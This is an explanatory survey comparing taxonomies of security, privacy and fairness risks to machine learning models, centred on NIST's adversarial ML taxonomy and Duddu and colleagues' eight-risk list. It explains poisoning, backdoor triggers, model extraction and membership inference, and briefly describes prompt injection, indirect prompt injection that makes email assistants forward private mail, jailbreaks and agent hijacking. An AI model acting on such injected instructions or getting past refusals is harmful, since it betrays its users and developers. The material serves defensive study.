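# Taxonomies of security, privacy and fairness risks to machine learning models

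## What counts as a risk to a machine learning model, and what a taxonomy of risks does

A machine learning model is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals, employers and lenders use such models to help make decisions about people, and these models can go wrong in ways that ordinary software does not. An outsider can trick a model into a wrong answer, copy it by sending it questions, or work out facts about the people whose records it was trained on. A model can also treat women worse than men without any outsider being involved. These are all risks, meaning ways in which a model can fail, leak information or treat groups unequally. An attack is a procedure an adversary uses to make a risk real, and an adversary is anyone who works against the model's owner or the people in its data. A defence is a change to the data, the training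 or the deployed model that is meant to reduce one named risk.

Researchers and public bodies sort these risks into categories, most often security, privacy and fairness. A taxonomy is a set of categories with a rule for placing each risk in one of them.

### A model that predicts income

Researchers in security, privacy and fairness have all used UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a data set of 48,842 records from a 1994 US census database. Each record describes one person by 14 attributes, among them age, education, occupation, marital status, race, sex and weekly working hours, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and counted more than three hundred papers on fairness alone that use them. They would like researchers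 to move on to newer data, with good reason. *Adult* is still useful to a newcomer because people have attacked models trained on it in most of the known ways.

A researcher building an income model sets some records aside for testing and trains the model on the rest. The model is a function, written *f*_θ, that takes a person's attributes *x* and returns a prediction. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A logistic regression, one of the simplest models, has one weight per attribute plus a constant; a neural network has many more parameters. For each training record, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the true label *y*. It then uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, to shift the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. It repeats this process until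 the loss stops falling. Ding and colleagues report 85% accuracy for a logistic regression on this task, but a program that answered "no" for everybody would be right about three times in four, because $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States in 1994.

Observables are whatever an adversary can see of a model. Someone who queries the income model over the internet sees its predictions, often with a confidence value such as 0.83. This is called black-box access. A participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, may also see the parameters, the gradients and the activations (the intermediate values inside a neural network). This is called white-box access.

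A threat model states what an adversary wants, knows and can do. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one possible threat model for the income model, the adversary wants a free copy of the model, can send in any record and read the confidence value, and knows neither the parameters nor the training data. If any of these conditions changes, so does the danger, so an attack's success rate is close to meaningless without a threat model.

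### The eight risks

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, list eight risks: three to security, four to privacy and one to fairness.

Evasion happens after training. The adversary alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. With *x* for a person's record, *y* for the true label and δ for the alteration, the adversary looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

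The attack finds, among all alterations no larger than ε, the one that makes the loss ℓ as high as possible. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) used *AMULET*, a software library for testing such risks, to run this attack on an income model that was right on about 82% of unaltered records. Accuracy fell to 74% at ε = 0.01, 44% at 0.03 and 21% at 0.1. These figures probably overstate what a real person could do, because some of the altered records may describe people who could not exist. An occupation, for example, cannot change by 0.03, whereas a photograph is still valid after a tiny change to every pixel.

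Poisoning happens earlier, when the adversary slips malicious records into the training data. For instance, adding a few hundred surgeons and lawyers labeled "under $50,000" makes the model learn a worse boundary between high and low earners. A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. Each planted record contains a trigger, such as a capital gain of exactly $1,111, and the label "over $50,000". The model then gives that label to anyone who reports that figure. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model otherwise behaves normally. Waheed and colleagues planted one in a model that classifies photographs of faces. It worked on about 96% of pictures with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 91%, the same as for a clean model.

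Model theft and model extraction give an adversary a copy of somebody else's model, either by taking the parameters themselves or by querying the model and building a copy from its answers. Duddu and colleagues call both unauthorized model ownership. Extraction can take few queries. A logistic regression with weights *w* and constant β returns the confidence value *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β)), which rearranges to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β. Each query therefore gives the adversary one linear equation, and a model with *d* input values has only *d* + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this against a logistic regression that they had trained on the Adult records and hosted with Amazon. They extracted an exact equivalent with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Withholding the confidence values slows the attack by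 a factor of up to 100 for some types of model but doesn't prevent it. Neural networks can't be solved this simply, but Waheed and colleagues extracted a copy of an undefended income network that agreed with the original on 99% of test records.

Membership inference is a privacy risk in which an adversary who already holds a person's record tries to learn whether it was in the training data. In the usual method, from *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the adversary trains shadow models on similar data. Since the adversary knows which records went into each shadow model, another model can be trained to recognize how outputs on those records differ from outputs on new ones. The attack failed on the income task, where 50.3% of the records it flagged as members really were members, compared with 50% for guessing. On a task with 100 categories of shopper, 93.5%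 of the flagged records were members. The shopping model was almost perfect on its training data but right on only 66% of new records, a gap known as overfitting, whereas the income model scored 84.8% on training data and 84.2% on new records. The income model also reveals little per query, because its outputs for "over" and "under" are complements and so amount to a single number.

Researchers disagree about how much this risk matters. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that experimenters usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, although in practice most candidates are non-members. If an attack flags half of all members and 5% of non-members, 91% of its flags are correct on a balanced test. When only one candidate in ten is a member, that share drops to 53%, and anyone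 flagged can plausibly deny being a member. Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95% of flags to be correct. They add that membership is not secret when the data cover a whole population, as a full census does. The harm also depends on the dataset. Learning that someone answered a labour survey reveals little of interest, whereas learning that their record trained a model for HIV patients discloses information about their health.

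The reassuring result for the income task may not carry over to newer designs. Some recent models for tabular data read a set of example records when making a prediction, without further training. *TabPATE* (2026) tested whether an adversary could tell which records were in that set. The adversary saw either labels alone or probabilities, and could either only observe or also insert extra examples. Information about membership leaked under all four threat models.

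Data reconstruction goes further, because the adversary starts without the record and tries to recover it. The name covers two different attacks. Duddu and colleagues use it for recovering entire training records, which for the income model would include a real respondent's age, job and marital status. The attack in Waheed and colleagues' library recovers the average record of a class, so its output would be the profile of a typical high earner, which a statistics office might publish itself.

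In attribute inference, an adversary deduces one hidden fact about a person, such as race or sex, from the model's behaviour. Waheed and colleagues inferred sex from an income model with 65.1% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) and race with 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. However, an Adult record that lists the person as a "husband" reveals his sex without the model, and the other attributes offer weaker hints. *Truth Serum* (2022), which tested attacks on gender and relationship status in the same data, therefore included a baseline network that guesses the hidden attribute from the rest of the record alone. Only the accuracy an attack gains over such a baseline should be attributed to the income model.

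Distribution inference, which many papers call property inference, concerns the training data as a whole. An adversary might want to know whether women made up half of the records or a third. The adversary trains a batch of shadow models on data with each proportion, then checks which batch the income model more closely resembles. The attack doesn't reveal any individual's record, but it can still do harm. Duddu and colleagues give the example of someone who uses census information to locate minority subgroups for redlining, the refusal of services to whole districts.

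The last risk, discriminatory behaviour, can arise without an adversary. It occurs when a model behaves differently for different subgroups, which are groups of people who share a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Suppose the income model predicts high earnings for 30% of men and 20% of women. The lower rate is 67% of the higher. A common rule of thumb from US guidance on hiring treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, so to pass, this model would have to predict high earnings for at least 24% of women. If the two rates were equal, the model would satisfy demographic parity.

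Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same model. Equal opportunity considers only people who actually earn over $50,000, and requires that the model correctly identify the same share of them in each subgroup. Accuracy may even make the model seem to favour women. Ding and colleagues found that a logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women, against 85% of people overall. This is because $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so a model that predicted that no woman earned more than that would be right for about 89% of women but miss every woman who did.

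### What people use a taxonomy for

SoK in the title of Duddu and colleagues' paper stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of security research paper that organizes existing results under one framework. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has included such papers since 2010, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website that collects them. The conference asks that they "evaluate, systematize, and contextualize existing knowledge". A convincing new taxonomy meets this requirement, but the conference may reject a survey without a full review if it adds no such insight.

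The most basic purpose of a taxonomy is to fix vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues describe the purpose of theirs as "establishing a common language", which is needed because papers define the same terms differently. For Duddu and colleagues, white-box access means being able to see a model's parameters and activations, while for Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A reader who compares two white-box results without noticing this difference may be comparing different threat models.

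A taxonomy also works as a checklist. A team that has hardened its income model against intruders can use the list of eight risks to see that it has done nothing about discriminatory behaviour. Waheed and colleagues checked 11 software libraries in this way. Seven covered part of one category, and none covered security, privacy and fairness together.

Their own library uses the same list to organize tests and tools. Each risk has slots for attacks, defences and metrics, so a newcomer with a better membership inference attack knows where to put it. The empty slots also show what the library lacks, namely defences against attribute inference and distribution inference, and attacks under discriminatory behaviour.

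The most ambitious use of a taxonomy is to predict the side effects of defences. A defence against one risk often raises or lowers another, which Duddu and colleagues call an unintended interaction. They conjecture that defences do this by changing how far a model overfits or memorizes its training records. If that is right, a list of risks and what each depends on would let practitioners foresee side effects "without expensive empirical evaluation", in the words of Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary by the research group behind the paper. But Waheed and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original framework, ran their own experiments and found that the strength and even the direction of an interaction vary with the data set, the model and the settings. They call direct measurement essential. Predictions from a taxonomy are therefore best used to decide what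 to measure first.

All four uses depend on the rule that places each risk. Its criteria should be clear enough for two people to put the same risk in the same category. It should also place every risk in exactly one category, or else counts of risks and searches for defences by category will be unreliable. Model extraction shows why these requirements are hard to meet. According to Tramèr and colleagues, somebody might extract a model to avoid paying for queries (a commercial motive), to learn about its training data (a privacy concern), or to prepare an evasion attack (a security concern). Duddu and colleagues classify extraction under security, while Vassilev and colleagues classify it under privacy, and each choice follows from a defensible rule.

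## NIST's taxonomy, which sorts attacks by what the attacker wants

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. It classifies model extraction under privacy because someone who extracts a model wants information. The latest final edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* came out in March 2025 and offers voluntary guidance to people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. NIST said at its release that it planned to update the document every year.

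The taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn statistical patterns from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. The taxonomy therefore includes rebuilding the income model from its answers but not copying the model's file from a server, even though the attacker ends up with much the same model either way.

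### The five axes

Vassilev and colleagues describe each attack along five axes. The first is the type of system. Predictive systems, such as the income model, assign a label or number to an input. Generative systems produce new content, such as text or images. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which write text in response to a prompt. The second axis is the life-cycle stage at which the attack happens, either training or deployment. The third is the attacker's goals, which the taxonomy uses as its main headings.

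The fourth axis is what the adversary can do. Against a predictive system, the adversary may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The list also includes a restriction called label limit, which means the adversary can add training records but can't choose their labels. Someone would face this limit if they could lie about their job in a survey but a tax office supplied the label, their true income. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

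The fifth axis is the attacker's knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know the design of a neural network but not its parameters. White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows a great deal, but researchers study them to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

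The backdoor that makes the income model predict "over $50,000" for anyone who reports a capital gain of exactly $1,111 is an attack on a predictive system. Its goal is an integrity violation, since the adversary wants to control the output. The adversary plants the records during training, and the attack is completed at deployment when someone submits a record with the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and deployment inputs.

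### The attacks under each goal

Three goals apply to both types of system. In an availability breakdown, the adversary keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, the adversary makes the system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that suit the adversary. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information, including details of the model itself. The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies to generative systems, where the adversary tries to get around restrictions that the owner has built in. The index of the 2025 edition lists these attacks:

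| Goal | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity violation | Evasion, black-box evasion, targeted poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label backdoors | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
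| Privacy compromise | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, distribution inference | Membership inference, data extraction, training data attacks, prompt extraction, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse enablement | None | Prompt injection |

In a clean-label attack, the adversary can't choose the labels. Model poisoning changes the model's parameters directly, for instance when one participant in federated learning sends a malicious update. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model run slowly or use more energy. Prompt injection uses text to override the instructions a developer gave to an LLM. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides that text in something the model will read.

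Many entries repeat because Vassilev and colleagues list a technique once for every goal it can serve. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker could hide instructions in an email for an LLM assistant to work through a long, pointless task before answering (availability), summarize the message wrongly (integrity) or forward private emails to the attacker (privacy). Anyone who counts attacks from the index will therefore count some of them several times.

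The index has other inconsistencies. One of its headings, supply chain attacks, describes how an attack arrives rather than what the attacker wants. The index also has no entry for attribute inference, one of the eight risks from the previous section, although the text discusses it next to data reconstruction.

Model extraction is the first entry under privacy compromises for predictive systems. It is not on the list for generative systems, but Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a privacy compromise there too, and cite researchers who recovered one layer of the parameters of commercial LLMs by querying them. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional computer security term is "confidentiality", but they chose "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use it for secrets about both models and people.

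That broad heading could mislead someone looking for a defence. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, protects against membership inference and data reconstruction. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data rather than the model. Extraction also fits poorly in a taxonomy based on attackers' goals, since it is often only a step toward another attack, such as evasion.

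### The triad behind the goals

The goals come from the CIA triad, three properties long used in computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A payroll database has confidentiality if only authorized people can read it, integrity if nobody can alter a salary without permission, and availability if staff can reach it on payday.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied the triad to machine learning. The paper, a systematization of knowledge, appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018. It expanded two earlier threat models, one of which came from Papernot's work on evasion. In that work, an attack changed about 4% of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit and made a neural network classify the image as a digit of the attacker's choice 97% of the time.

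In Papernot and colleagues' version, confidentiality covers both the model and its training data. Integrity concerns the model's outputs, and adversaries violate it by making the model produce outputs they choose. Availability makes more sense for a whole system than for a model alone. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an attacker who blocks a highway by feeding a self-driving car images that make it stop.

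They then added privacy as a fourth property, because a financial firm's model and a hospital's patient data need protection for different reasons. But they found that attacks on confidentiality and privacy are similar, since both extract information, and that attacks on integrity and availability often use the same methods. Their table of attacks on deployed models has two headings, integrity and privacy. It listed model extraction under privacy, beside membership inference, nine years before NIST's 2025 edition did.

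Papernot and colleagues also proposed a common cause for most attacks. The theory of machine learning promises good results only if the records a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A poisoner changes the training side of that match, and an evader changes the deployment side. For poisoning there is a known limit. If an adversary can alter each training record with probability β, a learning algorithm can bring its error down to ε only if

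$$\beta \le \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

Reaching 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1) requires that the adversary control no more than about 9% of the records. This limit holds for every learning algorithm.

This threat model already includes four of NIST's five axes: stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lacks the fifth, the split between predictive and generative systems. Papernot and colleagues focused on classifiers, as did most research on attacks at the time.

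### What changed between editions

NIST's first draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), instead arranged the field into attacks, defences and consequences. NIST never finalised it, and replaced it in March 2023 with a draft of the present document. The first final edition, dated 2023 but published in January 2024, already separated predictive from generative systems.

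The 2025 edition has much more on generative systems. It adds a section on agents, which are programs that prompt a model repeatedly and act on its outputs with tools such as a web browser. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or steal files, so a successful prompt injection can do more damage than in a chatbot that only produces text. Vassilev and colleagues also added a survey of benchmarks and the index of attacks. NIST attributed the revision to recent developments in the technology and to how businesses were using it.

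The fourth goal changed as well. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues called it abuse and discussed it under indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. In the 2025 edition it became misuse, and most of the discussion moved to direct prompting, where the attacker is the user. By then developers were training models to refuse harmful requests, and people were trying to get around those refusals with attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent.

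Misuse may not need its own category, because a jailbroken model fits Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an integrity violation. It fails at its intended task and produces what the attacker wants. One reason to separate the two is that they harm different people. Tampering with a chatbot's summaries harms users who trust them. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a crime, the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the system.

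The 2025 edition is still the latest final one. According to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST uploaded a corrected file in April 2025, and in June it reported an error on the first page of the index, which it left for a future revision. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft, which lists NIST researcher Hamin as its author, focuses on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index. It replaces the term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, but keeps the same hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

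### An easy case and a hard case

Membership inference is easy to classify because it is defined by its goal, which is to learn whether a record was in the training data. That makes it a privacy compromise. Against the income model, it targets a predictive system at deployment and needs only query access. The classification doesn't depend on the attacker's further motives, so it is the same for a blackmailer as for an auditor checking a defence.

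The choice of method makes no difference either. One version takes little compute and works without shadow models. The adversary computes the model's loss on a record and calls the record a member if the loss is lower than the average loss on training records. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's confidence in the true label. A confidence of 0.83 gives a loss of 0.19, and a confidence of 0.60 gives 0.51. If the average training loss were 0.32, the adversary would flag the first record as a member but not the second. Vassilev and colleagues report that this test and shadow models, which take far more compute, reach similar precision when the adversary can tolerate few false alarms.

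Poisoning is harder to place because the word describes a method without specifying the goal. Suppose an adversary wants the income model to discriminate against women, and plants records of high-earning women with the label "under $50,000". No heading in the taxonomy mentions discrimination. The closest match is targeted poisoning, an integrity violation, and specifically a variant called subpopulation poisoning, in which the adversary selects a group by its attributes and flips labels on records that resemble it. The attack requires little knowledge of the model and few poisoned records, though larger groups require more. It is also hard to stop, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for defences against it.

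The rule therefore classifies this attack as an integrity violation, but that label doesn't show that the attack is discriminatory. Suppose the model used to predict high earnings for 30% of men and 20% of women, and the poisoned model does so for 30% of men and 12% of women. The women's rate has fallen from 67% of the men's rate to 40%. If women make up a third of the records, fewer than three predictions in a hundred have changed, and a routine check of overall accuracy could easily miss that. Detecting the discrimination requires comparing the two groups, which is not part of the definition of an integrity violation.

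The same gap could also come from training data that reflects decades of unequal pay and promotion. Women would get the same predictions as from an attacked model, but the taxonomy would not cover this case because nobody attacked the model.

### Where NIST puts fairness

This exclusion is deliberate. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues stated that biases in data or algorithms are not intentional attacks, and put them out of scope even where an adversary might exploit them. The 2025 edition still excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, but it gives inaccuracy as the example and no longer mentions bias there. Papernot and colleagues also had no attack category for fairness, but listed it among the aims of defences. Duddu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by making fairness a third category beside security and privacy, and taxonomies written for audits do so by starting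 from the people harmed.

Fairness does come up in the 2025 edition as something a defence can damage. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a system optimized to resist attacks may be less accurate and less fair, and that a system optimized for accuracy alone tends to do poorly on both robustness and fairness. They also mention a trade-off between privacy and fairness. They cite other studies for these claims but don't measure how large the trade-offs are.

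Vassilev and colleagues recommend using Pareto optimality to choose among imperfect systems. A system is Pareto optimal if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. For example, one income model might be right on 85% of ordinary records and 20% of records altered by an attacker, a second on 82% and 60%, and a third on 80% and 50%. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so there seems to be no reason to choose it. But if the third treats men and women almost equally and the second does not, the third is Pareto optimal once fairness is included. The researchers therefore advise testing a new defence on all of these attributes at once, though they admit that this makes testing more expensive and comparisons harder.

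NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats fairness as a separate characteristic of a trustworthy system. Its third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, lists seven such characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. Because these are all properties a system should have, the framework can cover a failure whether or not anyone intended it. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can occur without intent to discriminate. The framework would therefore cover the income model trained on decades of unequal pay.

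NIST also cautions that removing harmful bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair. Predictions might be balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities still can't use the system. Measurements can show the size of a trade-off, such as the one between privacy and accuracy, but in NIST's view the choice depends on the values at stake in each setting.

NIST's framework and its taxonomy classify model extraction differently. The framework defines security as maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it lists the exfiltration of models through a system's endpoints as a common security concern. That description covers model extraction, which the taxonomy puts under privacy. They differ because the framework classifies problems by which property of the system has failed, while the taxonomy uses "privacy" for any loss of secret information.

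NIST is revising the framework, and a White House plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan's list, as NIST reports it, doesn't include fairness, but the current text explains fairness partly as a concern for equity, so at least the wording of that characteristic is likely to change.

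## The eight-risk list of Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, and who has reused it

Duddu and colleagues treat fairness as a separate category from security and privacy. They list three security risks (evasion, poisoning and unauthorized model ownership), four privacy risks (membership inference, data reconstruction, attribute inference and distribution inference) and one fairness risk (discriminatory behaviour). NIST catalogued attacks, so it could leave out failures that nobody causes on purpose. Duddu and colleagues wanted to know how a defence against one risk affects the other seven, and they had to include discrimination because some defences against attacks make models less fair.

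The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 and received a Distinguished Paper Award. It grew out of a narrower 2023 study, as Aalto University's Secure Systems Group recounts in *Unintended Interactions among ML Defenses and Risks* (2024). In that study, combining a technique for proving ownership of a copied model with differential privacy or adversarial training often weakened one of the defences or reduced the model's accuracy. This history probably explains why proof of ownership is so prominent among the defences.

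### The seven defences

Duddu and colleagues sort seven defences under the same three headings.

| Category | Defence | Risk it targets | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Adversarial training | Evasion | Trains the model on inputs altered the way an attacker would alter them |
| Security | Outlier removal | Poisoning | Finds training records unlike the rest, drops them and retrains |
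| Security | Watermarking | Unauthorized model ownership | Plants odd records for the model to memorize, then looks for traces of them in a suspected copy |
| Security | Fingerprinting | Unauthorized model ownership | Compares the behaviour of a finished model with that of a suspected copy |
| Privacy | Differential privacy | Membership inference, data reconstruction | Adds noise to the gradients in training so that no single record has much influence |
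| Fairness | Group fairness | Discriminatory behaviour | Adjusts the data, the training or the predictions so that subgroups get similar treatment |
| Fairness | Explanations | Discriminatory behaviour | Releases information about why the model made a prediction |

Attribute inference and distribution inference have no defence of their own. Attribute privacy and distribution privacy are methods for databases that add noise to query answers so that an outsider can't tell one attribute value, or one data set, from another. Duddu and colleagues left these methods out because adapting them to machine learning is an open problem. Waheed and colleagues know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against either risk.

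Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner prove that a model was copied, but they don't prevent copying. They also make it possible for a malicious accuser to claim that somebody else's independently trained model is a stolen copy. Duddu and colleagues put this false claim under unauthorized model ownership, along with the thief who disguises a stolen model. That category suits the false claim well, but the claim would be hard to fit under NIST's goals because the accuser hasn't learned anything secret or changed any model's output.

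### Testing the placings

Duddu and colleagues name their categories but don't state a rule for choosing between them. One possible rule, inferred from how they sort the risks, is that security risks damage or steal the model, privacy risks reveal something about the data, and fairness risks concern how the model treats subgroups. This fits all eight risks.

The eight-risk list puts model extraction under security because the owner loses the model, whatever the attacker wanted it for. NIST puts it under privacy. The security heading also helps people looking for defences, who will find watermarking and fingerprinting there. Unlike differential privacy, these address copied models.

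Distribution inference is harder to place. Duddu and colleagues call it a "privacy and confidentiality risk", and "confidentiality" matters because the secret can belong to an organization. Suppose a lender trains a model on its customers, and a competitor works out from the model that 70% of them are over 60. The competitor has learned a business secret without learning about any individual customer. In the redlining example, the people harmed are residents of a district, including many whose records were never in the data. Defences built for individuals are poorly suited to this risk. Differential privacy limits what one record can change, but removing one woman from 10,000 records moves the proportion of women by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A reader who takes privacy to mean protecting people could reasonably group distribution inference with model extraction, since both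 take secrets from an organization.

Explanations are on the fairness list because they can help people spot bias. They come in three kinds. The first scores how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, so an auditor of the income model might notice that being listed as a "husband" counts heavily. The second lists the training records that most influenced the prediction. The third, a counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change that would have led to a better outcome, such as five more working hours a week.

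Explanations don't change the model, so a model that discriminated before still does until somebody acts on what the explanation revealed. This makes them closer to a measurement tool than a defence, and they are not always reliable. Duddu and colleagues cite studies in which the quality of explanations differed between subgroups. Explanations can also give attackers useful information, which makes the fairness label seem too favourable. Aalto SSG now counts transparency as a separate pillar of trust, and explanations would fit better there.

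The list has four entries for privacy but only one for fairness. It divides privacy by what the attacker learns: that a record was used in training, the record itself, one attribute, or a proportion in the training data. It could have divided fairness too. Amulet, a library by Waheed and colleagues, measures discriminatory behaviour in five ways, and these can disagree. For example, if 300 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women earn over $50,000, a model that flags 60% of the high earners in each group, and nobody else, satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But it flags 180 men and 66 women, so the women's rate is only 37% of the men's, below the 80% that a common rule of thumb requires. To equalise the rates without changing the men's predictions, the model would have to flag 180 women, at least 70 of them wrongly, because only 110 are high earners.

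With a single fairness entry, a table of side effects can't show that a defence improved one fairness measure and worsened another. Duddu and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that evidence linking fairness constraints to membership inference assumes equalized odds, which requires equal rates of correct and false flags across subgroups. The result for demographic parity, they note, is unclear. The uneven division of risks also distorts totals, because the number of side effects in each category depends partly on how many risks the list places there. Seven defences and eight risks make 56 pairs, of which 28 involve a privacy risk and seven involve fairness.

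### A risk without an adversary

A more basic difference between discriminatory behaviour and the other seven risks is that discrimination needs no adversary. The damage from evasion depends on how much the attacker can alter the input, while a gap between men's and women's predictions doesn't depend on an attacker at all. An attacker can also look for a way around a new defence, whereas decades of unequal pay recorded in the data don't change in response to one. An evasion attack may never come, but a discriminatory model treats people unequally every day it is in use. The same upward arrow in a table therefore means a worse outcome if an attack occurs when it refers to evasion, and a worse outcome in ordinary operation when it refers to discrimination.

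The 2024 paper doesn't discuss the difference. In 2026 Duddu and three co-authors returned to the list in a second systematization of knowledge, about adversaries who help one another. They concede in a footnote that discriminatory behaviour needs no adversary. They then assume an adversary who measures the discrimination of a deployed model. This lets them ask whether someone who poisons the training data can increase the discrimination that this adversary measures, and whether the measurement can help with another attack.

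The survey answers the first question, having found seven papers in which poisoning or backdoors made models more discriminatory. It does not answer the second. Its discussion of attacks on deployed models omits discriminatory behaviour, on the grounds that no attack corresponds to it. Its table of what each attacker must know and be able to do also leaves it out. This is not surprising, because the assumed adversary does nothing harmful and takes the same measurements an auditor would.

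The eight-risk list mixes methods with outcomes, which is untidy in a taxonomy but helpful to someone investigating a case. If someone poisons the income model so that it discriminates against women, the list has entries for both the poisoning and the resulting discrimination, while NIST's scheme records only an integrity violation.

### The list as the plan of a software library

Waheed and colleagues organized Amulet by risk. Each attack produces output that the metrics for its risk accept, so a researcher can score a new attack on the same measures as an old one. Almost every attack and defence takes a trained model and some settings as input. The exception is poisoning, which takes a data set because there is no model to attack yet.

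The library's main set has seven attacks and six defences, and works on images and tables. A revised version extends it to text with three new modules. The library offers adversarial debiasing against discriminatory behaviour. In this method, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict a person's subgroup from the model's behaviour, while the model is trained to make that prediction fail.

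Waheed and colleagues built Amulet after examining 11 earlier libraries. Grouped by their main subject, these are:

| Category | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Security | CleverHans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, DEEPSEC, TrojanZoo |
| Privacy | ML-Doctor, ML Privacy Meter, DPMLBench, Opacus |
| Fairness | AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, Captum |

They judged each library on whether it covered a wide range of risks, was consistent to use, was easy to extend, and let a user test how a defence affects a risk it wasn't designed for. None covered all three categories of risk. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had the fullest coverage of security, ML-Doctor of privacy and Fairlearn of fairness. Ten of the 11 were internally consistent, but their designs differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Five were easy to extend. None let a user test side effects across categories; at best, a user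 could run a defence against the risk it was meant for.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A library counted as easy to extend if it had a detailed guide for contributors, but that is little indication of how much work an extension takes. Waheed and colleagues also chose requirements that describe what they wanted Amulet to be. The central finding doesn't depend on such judgments, though, because anyone can check whether a library contains all three kinds of module. The survey also revealed another disagreement about model extraction. ML-Doctor, the most complete privacy library, includes it, while Waheed and colleagues count it as a security risk.

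Amulet covers many risks but has only one attack for most of them, so a reassuring score may only mean that the attack was too weak. It also can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy, so it can measure unintended interactions but not some of the most likely conflicts between defences.

### Attacks that strengthen each other

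The 2026 paper by Duddu and colleagues uses the same eight risks to study collusion, in which one adversary uses the results of another's attack. In its opening example, someone searching for an input that fools a model may send many queries and throw away every answer except the last. Someone else who wants to extract the model could use all of those answers, so the two have a reason to share the cost, or one could sell the data to the other. Criminals already trade stolen data this way for use in later crimes such as identity theft.

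The survey distinguishes two types of collusion. In train-test collusion, the first adversary poisons the training data so that a later attack on the finished model works better. For example, the poison might make the model memorize more unusual records or widen the difference between its outputs for men and women. In test-time collusion, both adversaries attack the finished model, and the first supplies knowledge that the second lacks, such as some real training records, the make-up of the training data, or a working copy of the model. The survey found 28 papers on the first type and 12 on the second.

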